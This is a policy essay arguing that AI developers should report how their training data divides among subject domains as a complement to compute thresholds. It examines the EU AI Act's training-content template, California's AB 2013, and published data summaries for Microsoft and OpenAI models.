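# Reporting what AI models are trained on as a complement to compute thresholds

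## What compute thresholds measure and what they leave out

A compute threshold is a legal line that sorts AI models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. Regulators began setting such thresholds in 2023 as an easy way to identify the few models that might be capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act presumes that models above the threshold pose "systemic risk", and their developers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A US executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences,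 but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Compute thresholds measure the number of operations used in training, regardless of whether the data is cooking blogs or virology papers. The proposal is therefore that developers also report how their training data divides among subject domains. A regulator could then flag a model whose data is concentrated in a hazardous domain, such as parts of biology or offensive cybersecurity, even if the model is small. A flag would justify a closer look but would not establish that the model is dangerous.

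### From tokens to FLOP

Pretraining is usually the longest stage in building a language model. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the prediction error. Post-training follows, using smaller sets of worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The data mixture is the proportions in which a developer combines different kinds of data, and a subject's domain share is the fraction of tokens that belongs to it.

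Training compute is the total number of operations in all this. For pretraining, engineers estimate it with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens seen in training, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's guidelines put an example model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the same figure the formula gives.

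Training a model with 70 billion parameters (N) on 15 trillion tokens (D) takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a bit under two-thirds of the EU threshold. This is a realistic size. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists the same estimate for Meta's Llama-3-70B. Suppose 0.1% of the tokens, or 15 billion, come from one hazardous domain and most of the rest are ordinary web pages. If the developer raises that share to 40%, or six trillion tokens, by replacing web pages, N and D stay the same, so the model is still at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and under the threshold.

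Compute thresholds leave out smaller models, whatever they are trained on. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Training a model with seven billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below that threshold even if every token comes from the same hazardous domain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a model above 10^23 FLOP can also fall outside the definition, and so outside the rules for general-purpose models, if it is so specialised that it lacks general abilities across a broad range of tasks.

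### What an average hides

Compute predicts a model's loss (its average error at guessing the next token) well. Within a family of similar models, loss falls as compute grows, following a smooth curve called a scaling law.

The loss is an average over all the text in the test, so each domain contributes its own loss multiplied by its share of that text. If virology makes up 0.1% of the test text and the model's loss on virology halves from 2.0 to 1.0, the overall loss falls by only 0.001. Someone who looked only at the overall loss would miss a large gain in one narrow skill.

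*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) explains why models normally learn narrow skills late. Training minimises average error, so a model learns common patterns early, while rare ones need more training time or a bigger model. Extra size mostly improves performance on the rare material. It seems that a developer who made that material common in the training data could get the same skill from a smaller model. This is an inference from Hooker's account and needs its own evidence, but using domain shares as a warning sign depends heavily on it.

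### Why regulators start with compute

The fullest defence of compute thresholds comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They do not claim that compute measures danger. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, and since every link is loose they call the result "a very crude proxy for risk". Their case is that a first filter needs other virtues besides accuracy:

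- It should track risk at least roughly.
- An official should be able to count it cheaply and get one number.
- The developer should know it early, ideally before training begins.
- Outsiders should be able to check it. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design.

They add that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute normally gets a weaker model, and that compute tracks cost. At the prices they assumed in 2024, a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, so the rule did not affect most start-ups and universities. A model above the threshold should then be properly evaluated, and the results, rather than the FLOP count, should generally determine what safeguards it needs.

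These criteria are a good way to evaluate data disclosure. Heim and Koessler have already used them to give preliminary scores to eleven possible metrics, including the "amount and quality of training data".

| Criterion | Training compute | Amount and quality of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Medium to high |
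| Measurable before development and deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Externally verifiable | High | Medium to high |
| Correlation with cost | High | Medium to high |

In Heim and Koessler's table, data scores respectably and ties with compute on risk, but the row covers the amount and quality of data rather than domain shares. The amount is already part of the compute figure, as the D in the formula. Quality includes how dense and diverse the information is, and they note that it has no standard measure. A domain share is a third property and would probably score differently. Developers know it early, because they plan their mixture before they train. It is harder to measure than compute, because someone has to decide what belongs to "virology" and then sort trillions of tokens accordingly. Cloud companies can't check it as they can check compute, because chip-hours look the same whatever the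 text. Domain shares also don't track cost. This is deliberate, because the proposal is meant to catch cheap models, but it means the rule could fall on small laboratories that compute thresholds were designed to spare.

Under the AI Act, the Commission may classify a model as posing systemic risk even when it falls below 10^25 FLOP. The criteria it must consider include the quality and size of the training data, and questions about the data's subject matter would fit naturally under that criterion.

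### Hooker's objection

Hooker thinks training compute is too crude a proxy to base thresholds on, and is becoming a worse one. Small models keep overtaking big ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of 38.6% to 77.2% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, which is more than twenty times its size. Hooker credits better data, better training methods and techniques that add ability after training, such as letting the model look things up or reason at length before it answers. None of these needs much training compute. A threshold would also treat two models with equal FLOP the same even if only one had been through safety training. No government, Hooker adds, has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Hooker proposes a threshold that is adjusted each year as the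 field changes, together with an index that combines several measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about what the thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude measure and that algorithms improve, but argue that the improvement is gradual and that regulators can adjust the thresholds to keep up. Methods applied after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in compute, but Heim and Koessler doubt that this lets a model skip several generations. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that although small models sometimes outperform larger ones, the frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in those models first.

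Hooker's examples compare models by parameters, but the law counts operations, and the contrast is less dramatic by that measure. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which makes roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and Gupta and colleagues list Falcon 180B at 3.8 × 10^24. Llama-3 8B therefore outperformed Falcon 180B with under a twentieth of the parameters but about a fifth of the compute. The two models also come from different generations and used different recipes, whereas Heim and Koessler's claim is about what more compute does when the recipe stays fixed, so both can be right. Compute is a sensible place to look for the first model anywhere with some new and unforeseen general ability. Hooker's objection is much stronger when the aim is to notice a model that is good at one particular dangerous thing. Heim and Koessler come close to granting this for specialised biological tools,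 where they say that data quality matters far more than it does for general-purpose models and that the scaling laws are not well established.

Later work raises further problems with compute thresholds. *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, an essay by Hooker that Dubach reviewed in January 2026, argues that scaling laws predict pretraining loss, not performance on actual tasks. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold might match one above it if its operator uses enough computing power when running it. A report on training data would not capture that additional computing power either.

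### The case for data

Hooker's index could include data. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company where Hooker then led research, supports including it because it treats the composition of the dataset as itself a source of risk. A model trained on harmful material can produce harmful output even at low compute. Gupta and colleagues make a longer argument, but some of its premises are stronger than others.

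The case for reporting training data starts from the claim that a model's capabilities depend on its data as well as its size. In a thought experiment offered in support, a model with trillions of parameters is trained only on Shakespeare, and so may never be able to reason about the design of chemical weapons. The example is hard to dispute and shows that size is not enough, but it gives little indication of how much chemistry data a model would need.

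Next they claim that a small model with specific enough data can match a large one. They cite a test of picking out objects in photographs, in which UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 out of 100 and Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. They also cite a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at answering questions after researchers trained it to work from retrieved documents. These results are real but only loosely relevant, because neither comparison varied the share of one domain in the training data while holding everything else constant, and neither measured a hazardous skill.

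The third premise would explain the second. Gupta and colleagues hypothesize that a model first has to become fluent in a kind of output, which takes parameters, and that after this its correctness depends mainly on data. If they are right, above some model size a regulator learns more from the data than from the FLOP count. They leave finding that size for any given task to future work.

Finally, Gupta and colleagues hold that powerful models cannot reason without having memorised information, so a model that never saw a sensitive fact is extremely unlikely to produce it. This supports filtering out dangerous material, but it is weaker support for relying on domain shares. They stress that large models can memorise and repeat items that make up a negligible part of the data, especially unusual or duplicated ones, and that models can combine harmless facts into something harmful. Users can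 also supply missing documents when they use the model. A low domain share therefore cannot show that a model is safe, though a high one may well be a reason to examine it.

Their remedy is better documentation of datasets, with a standard scheme for ranking risky information as a first approximation of what a model might do. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, go further towards a legal duty. They observe that most earlier work on data law dealt with harm to consumers and creators through breaches of privacy or copyright. They focus instead on the models. Training or fine-tuning a frontier model requires data, so whoever can see or control the data has some control over the model, particularly over which dangerous abilities it acquires. They concede that the main difficulty is that many people can use the same data at once, copying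 it costs almost nothing, and models increasingly generate it. They conclude that policing data everywhere is hopeless, and turn to the organisations that produce, collect, sell and train on it. One of their proposals is to require reporting of a dataset's composition to a government auditor.

In *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, Thakur and Hausenloy warn that data written by models could undermine both compute governance and data governance. For example, a developer might have a large model write a compact, specialized training set for a small one. The small model's FLOP count would stay low, and the origin of its knowledge would become harder to trace.

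The more recent argument is for using the two signals together. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) takes up Gupta and colleagues' point about small models and specific data, and proposes that governments regulate data before they regulate models. But data is hard to police, while large-scale computing is easy to detect and count. Compute can therefore show that a training run took place, but another signal has to show what data went into it. There is also an administrative reason to want a second signal. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator would have to decide which of these to examine first, and domain shares might help with that even if they never caught a small model.

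The value of reporting training data depends on whether a domain's share of the data predicts a dangerous ability better than compute alone does. It also depends on whether anyone outside the company can verify the report, when the cloud provider's records show only chip-hours, and on whether developers will accept disclosure, since training data is what they are most secretive about.

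## What developers must already report about training data

The EU already makes developers publish a document about their training data, so adding domain shares to that document may be the simplest way to collect them. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025).

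The form's main purpose is to help people with "legitimate interests", above all copyright holders, enforce their rights. The Commission also wants the summary to help people protect their personal data, to help companies that build on a model check the data for diversity, and to show whether a developer trained on its users' data or on another model's output. The purpose closest to public safety is helping researchers study a model's limitations and "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". The form was not designed with dangerous capabilities in mind, and a publisher checking whether a developer copied its journals has little need to know what percentage of the training data is virology.

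### The template field by field

The form begins with the names of the provider and the model, the date the model reached the EU market and, if the developer modified an existing model, the name of that model. The developer then reports the amount of training data by ticking one of three size bands for each modality, or kind of data.

| Modality | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
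| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000. A developer with two billion tokens of film reviews and another with one trillion tokens of virology would report the same band. The model from the previous section that trained on 15 trillion tokens would be in the highest band whether 0.1% or 40% of those tokens came from the hazardous domain. Developers can instead give an approximate size in another unit, and they can leave out datasets that keep changing.

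The reported size is measured after the data is cleaned and before training starts, so it seems to count a document once even if the model trains on it ten times. Developers can easily raise a domain's share of training by repeating its documents, and the summary would not show it.

Along with the size, the developer describes the types of content in general terms. For text, the Commission's examples are fiction and non-fiction, scientific text, press publications, legal and official documents, social media comments and source code. These are closer to genres than subjects, so "scientific text" covers both astronomy and virology, and "source code" covers both online shops and hacking tools. The developer also gives the date of the newest data, the languages in the dataset and, where the information is relevant and easy to get, regional or demographic characteristics.

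The second part of the form is about sources, and the level of detail varies a lot between them.

**Public datasets** are collections that a third party has compiled and offers as free downloads. The developer must name and link to each "large" one, meaning any that exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same modality used in training. If 10 of the 15 trillion tokens came from public datasets, the cut-off would be 300 billion tokens, and the developer would not have to name a public collection of 200 billion tokens of virology. That collection would fall under a general description of the remaining datasets. The Commission suggests that this description give the modality, language, dates and nature of the content (personal, copyrighted or machine-generated, for example), but does not suggest giving the subject. Because the cut-off is relative, the rule reveals more about small models. A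 developer who used only 100 billion tokens of public text would have to name any dataset above three billion.

Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset. A developer who uses only its chemistry pages still reports the dataset as Common Crawl, because filtering a dataset does not make it a new one under the Commission's rules. But the developer must indicate the general approach to choosing the pages, which might reveal the focus on chemistry.

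**Licensed and private data.** Developers state whether they have commercially licensed data from rights holders, answering yes or no, and tick the modality. A licence for a virology publisher's entire archive would appear as "yes" and "text". For private datasets from other third parties, developers must list the main ones that are publicly known and describe the others in general terms.

**Crawled websites.** Developers that use crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, must name them, explain their purpose and behaviour, give the period of collection and describe the kinds of sites visited, such as news, forums, educational sites or government portals. They must also list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

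Here "domain" means a website's name, such as example.com, whereas a domain share concerns a subject. It is hard to work out domain shares from a list of websites, because a university's website can hold the pages of both its virologists and its medieval historians, and virology papers are scattered over many journals' sites. The ranking depends on volume, but developers do not have to publish the volumes, so readers could not tell how many tokens came from even a site devoted entirely to virology. The list also leaves out websites whose pages the developer obtained through Common Crawl or another public dataset.

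**User data and synthetic data.** Developers disclose whether they trained on people's conversations with their models or on data from their other services, and describe those services. For synthetic data, which other AI models generated, they give the modality and name any general-purpose model on the market that produced it. If the generating model is not on the market, they describe it, including the general content of its training data where they know it and rights holders may need it. This slightly eases Thakur and Hausenloy's worry about a large model generating a specialised training set for a small one. A reader would learn which model generated the data, but not how much it generated or on what subject. A last field covers all other data, such as digitised books and examples written by paid annotators.

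The third part of the form covers copyright opt-outs and measures against content that is illegal under EU law, in particular child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and infringing copies. The developer describes these measures in general terms. Virology papers are legal, so a developer who removed them to make a model safer would not have to report it here. The Commission also expressly excludes data selection meant to increase a model's capability, the practice a regulator looking for concentrated data would most want to know about.

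The Commission deliberately left out proportions, partly to protect trade secrets. Under paragraph 22 of its notice, developers don't have to reveal the "exact mix and composition" of their sources. The template requires only the total size of each modality across all sources, in very broad ranges. Developers can volunteer more in the comment boxes. Even a complete mix of sources would show only how much of the data was crawled, licensed, synthetic and so on, and someone would still have to sort each of these by subject.

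### Who has to file

The duty covers all general-purpose models on the EU market, including open-source models and those that pose no systemic risk, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template confirms that the summary is due by the time the model goes on the market. Developers know their data mixture before they train, but a regulator who relied on the summary would first see it at release. By contrast, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, which may be well before training ends.

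Companies that modify somebody else's model are mostly exempt from this duty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the scope of the rules, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. Even then, it must report only the data it added.

This exemption matters a great deal for domain shares, because an obvious way to specialise a model is continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a large new dataset. The 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough to train the same model on another five trillion tokens, by the formula in the previous section. A company that downloaded the model and added 100 billion tokens of virology would use 2% of this allowance and would not have to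 publish anything about them. If the original provider did the same, it would have to update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data required a materially significant change.

### Protein and DNA models

The duty also depends on what counts as a general-purpose model. The Act's definition is loose, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add the test mentioned in the previous section, which requires training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language (as text or audio), images or video. The Commission included language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other modality gives such a wide range of capabilities. It included models that turn text into images or video because their output is flexible enough, although they can do less.

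A highly specialised model, such as one that only transcribes speech, does not count even if it passes the test. A model that fails the test still counts if, exceptionally, it displays "significant generality" and performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently.

The Commission's examples do not include protein or DNA models. The closest example is a model built specifically for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems", which the Commission treats as out of scope if that is all the model does well.

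In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a family of protein-design models that take part of a protein's sequence, structure or function and fill in the rest. They think ESM3 could make several steps in developing a biological weapon easier and would like the Act to cover it, but they conclude that at present it does not appear to be meaningfully regulated. The Commission seems to use "language" to mean human language, which ESM3 neither takes in nor produces. They find the Act itself more ambiguous. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general, and the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. But the Act does not settle whether versatility within a single field is enough to make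 a model general.

Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, agrees that the guidelines exclude such models on their face, and proposes two ways to bring them in:

- The Commission could declare that sequences of amino acids or DNA are a language. The guidelines do not expressly limit the word to human language, and they already count computer code as text, which helps this reading. The Commission's reasons for singling out language count against it, since people do not communicate in protein sequences.
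- The Commission could use the exception for models that fail the test but are general anyway. ESM3 handles sequence, structure and function, and Hopkins argues that this amounts to storing knowledge and reasoning across biology. This seems the better route, because nobody has to redefine a word, but it would probably mean deciding model by model, which Hopkins wants to avoid.

The two accounts also differ on compute. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest ESM3, which anyone can download, but their own figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens give only about 6.5 × 10^21. Hopkins attributes 10^24 to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, and this is much more plausible. If Hopkins is right, the largest ESM3 meets the test's compute condition but not its language condition, and the downloadable version meets neither.

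Under the current guidelines, a model trained only on protein or DNA sequences most likely falls outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so its developer wouldn't have to publish a summary. This isn't certain, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission couldn't bring such a model under the rules by designating it a systemic risk, because that power covers only models that are already general-purpose. A language model with protein sequences mixed into its training text would be covered if it passed the compute test and could do a wide range of tasks.

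For a pure protein model, reporting only the share of training data that comes from biology would add little, because everyone already knows the model trained on biology. A finer breakdown, such as the share of sequences that come from viruses, would be more useful. For a language model, the public often doesn't know what share of the training data comes from biology.

### What the AI Office can get in confidence

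The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can request more information than the public sees. The AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the technical documentation that providers must keep and hand over on request. For training data, this includes "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies", the number of data points and "their scope and main characteristics". Providers must also document how they obtained and selected the data, and how they checked it for unsuitable sources and biases. The list is a minimum and applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

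The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments through which providers can show that they comply, turns this into a standard *Model Documentation Form*. These are its fields on data, under their exact names:

| Field | What the provider enters | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| "Data type/modality" | Boxes for text, images, audio and video, with space for others | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model |
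| "Data provenance" | Boxes for web crawling, public datasets, private datasets, user data, synthetic data and other means | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model |
| "How data was obtained and selected" | Methods of obtaining, selecting and annotating data, in about 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| "Number of data points" | Size of the training, testing and validation data, to two significant figures for the AI Office and one for national authorities | AI Office, national authorities |
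| "Scope and main characteristics" | General description, "such as domain (e.g. healthcare, science, law,...)", geography and language, in about 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| "Data curation methodologies" | How the provider cleaned, standardised or augmented the data, in about 300 words | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model |
| "Measures to detect unsuitability of data sources" | Methods of finding sources unsuited to the model's intended uses, including illegal content, in about 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
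| "Measures to detect identifiable biases" | Methods of addressing biases in the data, in about 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |

"Scope and main characteristics" is the closest any of these EU documents comes to a domain share. "Domain" here means a subject, but the provider only has to describe the subjects, not give their proportions. The description "general web text, code, law and life sciences" could fit a model whose training data is 0.1% virology or one whose data is 40% virology.

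The rest of the form is much more exact. The AI Office can get the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the training compute, each to two significant figures. It can therefore recalculate the compute figure from the other two, but it has only a short prose description of the data's subject matter. Adding a column of percentages to that field would fill the gap in principle, though people would first have to agree on the categories.

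When the AI Office requests information from the form, it must state the legal basis and purpose, ask only for the items it strictly needs, and keep the answers confidential. Subject percentages are not among the items on the form. The Commission might be able to get them through its general power to request information, or by arguing that "main characteristics" in Annex XI includes proportions, but neither looks certain to work.

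Providers of open-source models do not have to keep this documentation if the licence is genuinely free, the weights and architecture are public, nobody charges for the model and it does not pose systemic risk. For a small open model, which anyone can download and its developer cannot recall, the AI Office would normally have only the public summary.

### Enforcement so far

The duty to publish summaries has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty took effect. If they cannot recover some of the information about an older model, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, they can leave gaps and explain them. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is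 higher. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. By the time of the requests, Mätzler writes, the AI Office expected providers to have checked whether their models were general-purpose, drafted their documentation, and either signed the Code of Practice or complied in some other way.

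Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Many developers had published little or no information. Some developers of the most advanced models received separate questions about protecting their models from theft, giving outside evaluators access and monitoring use after release. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

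These requests may well produce more summaries, but even a perfectly completed template would lack domain shares. The Commission has since turned to incidents. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

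The Commission could add proportions when it revises the template. It promised to review the template where necessary in light of experience, possibly before August 2026. In May 2026, its download page still listed only the July 2025 version.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering 12 categories of information. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) lists several of them: the sources or owners of the data, whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material, how the developer cleaned it, and when the developer collected and first used it. The statute allows estimates and ranges and does not define how much detail is enough.

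The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic addressed all 12 categories. OpenAI wrote a short narrative, and Anthropic used a numbered list that followed the statute. Neither company named any dataset, archive or source. Both mentioned publicly available information, non-public data from partners, user data, human-written training data and synthetic data, and both acknowledged that some of it may be under copyright. Anthropic added that it collects public data with a general-purpose web crawler, and OpenAI said it takes steps to reduce personal data.

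PYMNTS expects other developers to copy this approach unless the state issues guidance or takes enforcement action, and some may wait for the outcome of a lawsuit against the statute. The EU template is stricter in at least one respect, since it requires developers to name any large public datasets they use. The California filings name no source whose contents anyone could inspect, so an outsider has no basis for estimating a domain share.

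## What the published summaries reveal

Developers can write more in a summary than the template requires, so the published summaries might identify specialised models even if they don't give proportions. One test is to delete the model's name from a summary and see whether a reader could still tell that the model specialises in a hazardous domain. Microsoft has published summaries for three closely related models, one of which it built for cybersecurity. Comparing them shows which fields change when a developer specialises a model.

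### Three models from Microsoft

MAI-Thinking-1 is a general-purpose language model. Microsoft used it as the base for the coding model MAI-Code-1-Flash, which in turn is the base for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a model that finds and fixes security flaws in software. The table compares the main fields in Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) and *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026).

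| Field | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Code-1-Flash | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Types of content | Code, academic articles, maths and science pages, books, general web pages, synthetic text | The general model's data, plus more code and software-engineering tasks | Code and software-engineering tasks, plus synthetic cybersecurity tasks |
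| Large public datasets | GitHub, Wikipedia, Common Crawl | GitHub, Wikipedia, Common Crawl | GitHub, Wikipedia, Common Crawl |
| Most-crawled websites | Kinds of site, no names | Identical text | Identical text |
| User data | Conversations with Microsoft's consumer Copilot | Prompts from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant | Prompts from GitHub Copilot |
| Synthetic data from unreleased models | Maths, science, software engineering, safety reasoning and other tasks | Nine named sets, mostly for coding | The same nine sets |
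| Purpose of data selection | Broad general coverage | Software engineering | Defensive cybersecurity |

The cybersecurity summary passes the test easily. Microsoft mentions, in the field for types of content, synthetic tasks for finding, confirming, prioritising and repairing vulnerabilities. It also says that post-training included vulnerability scanning, writing patches and "proof-of-concept generation". A proof of concept is a program that demonstrates a flaw by exploiting it. Some of this data therefore trains the model in a skill that attackers also need, although Microsoft describes the purpose as defensive.

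This was about the easiest case possible, though, because Microsoft put "Cyber" in the model's name and had no reason to hide the specialisation in the summary. The template asks only for a general description of the content, so Microsoft could have written "source code, software-engineering tasks and synthetic text", which would have been true and arguably sufficient. If it had also left out its comments about cybersecurity elsewhere, most of the rest would have matched the coding model's summary word for word. A developer that wanted to hide a specialisation could do this without stating anything false.

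Microsoft added one of the most revealing fields, "Rationale or purpose of data selection", which isn't on the Commission's template. Microsoft says there that it chose the data to specialise the model for security work that general datasets don't represent well. It also added the date when it first used the data and a question about whether it had cleaned the data, both of which California's AB 2013 covers. Microsoft may therefore be using one document for both the EU and California, in which case some of this detail is there because of California's law.

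The section on synthetic data is less helpful. It lists only the coding model's nine datasets, with names such as "Repo Commit Sampling" and "SWE Instruction Following", and omits the synthetic cybersecurity tasks. Microsoft also gives the same reason for using synthetic data in both summaries, and that reason concerns coding. Microsoft probably copied this section from the earlier summary without updating it. It also seems to have made another mistake in the general model's summary, where it ticks text as the only kind of data but lists images among its public datasets.

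The identical text about websites is easier to defend, because the two later models inherited the general model's crawled data. But it would be of little use even for a model with its own crawl. The template requires developers to list the most-crawled domain names, but Microsoft instead describes kinds of site, such as "scientific and academic publishers and archives". A reader can't tell whether these publishers specialise in virology or medieval history.

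All three summaries introduce a list of data categories with the words "Approximate composition by category includes", but none gives any category's share. Microsoft states that it used "a higher proportion of code" for the coding model than for the general one, without giving either proportion. It must have had some figures to make that comparison, but left them out of the summaries.

### Over 10 trillion tokens

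All three Microsoft models are in the highest size band for text, as are many others. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compared summaries for eleven models from seven developers, apparently before enforcement began in August 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark were all in the top band, and so was SmolLM3, an open Hugging Face model with only three billion parameters. Maynard concludes that the band separates small or older models from large modern ones but is useless for finer distinctions. A developer with 12 trillion tokens would tick the same box as one with 50 trillion.

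The band can't replace a compute figure either, because two developers could report the same data size for models that took very different amounts of compute to train. By the formula 6 × N × D, training a model with three billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training one with 200 billion parameters on the same text takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

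A bigger problem for detecting specialisation is that a model inherits its size band from the model it builds on. Microsoft counts the general model's data in the totals for the two later models, so it would report the top band for the cybersecurity model regardless of how much security data it added. If the inherited data came to exactly 10 trillion tokens, the published summary would be consistent with Microsoft adding one billion tokens of cybersecurity data, which would be 0.01% of the total, or one trillion, which would be 9%.

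The Commission could reduce this problem by asking developers to report separately the data they added to an earlier model. Companies that become providers by modifying someone else's model already have to do this. For MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the new data would then have its own size band. But the middle band is so wide that this would help only modestly unless the Commission also narrowed the bands.

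Even exact token counts might understate how much Microsoft specialised this model. Microsoft combined its security tasks with reinforcement learning in "real-world executable security environments", so the model practised on software as it ran and received rewards for successful attempts. In this kind of training, the model writes much of the text it learns from. Counting that text as training data could greatly change the domain share, but the template has no obvious place for it.

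### What general models' summaries contain

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a leading general model trained on text, images, audio and video, each in the highest size band. It does not mention biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The nearest terms are "scientific and technical content", "technical documentation" and "source code". For the most relevant crawled websites, OpenAI lists categories such as academic, research and patent repositories, legal and government resources, and document-sharing services.

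Some passages are vague enough that they could hide a lot of specialised material. OpenAI writes that it used specialised models to generate synthetic data for domains where training data is scarce. Those domains might include vulnerability research and laboratory virology, or Breton grammar and tax law. OpenAI also paid experienced professionals to create examples of "real-world knowledge work" but does not name their professions.

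OpenAI dated this summary 2 September 2026. The next day, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own safety framework. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. Someone using training summaries to look for dangerous models would have flagged MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and missed Astra.

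This doesn't mean that OpenAI concealed a specialisation. Astra is a general model, and its skill at hacking may come mostly from being very good at programming and reasoning. If so, its share of cybersecurity data could be small, and reporting that share might not have raised a flag either. Or OpenAI may have trained it on a lot of security material. The summary is compatible with both explanations, which have quite different implications for a rule based on domain shares.

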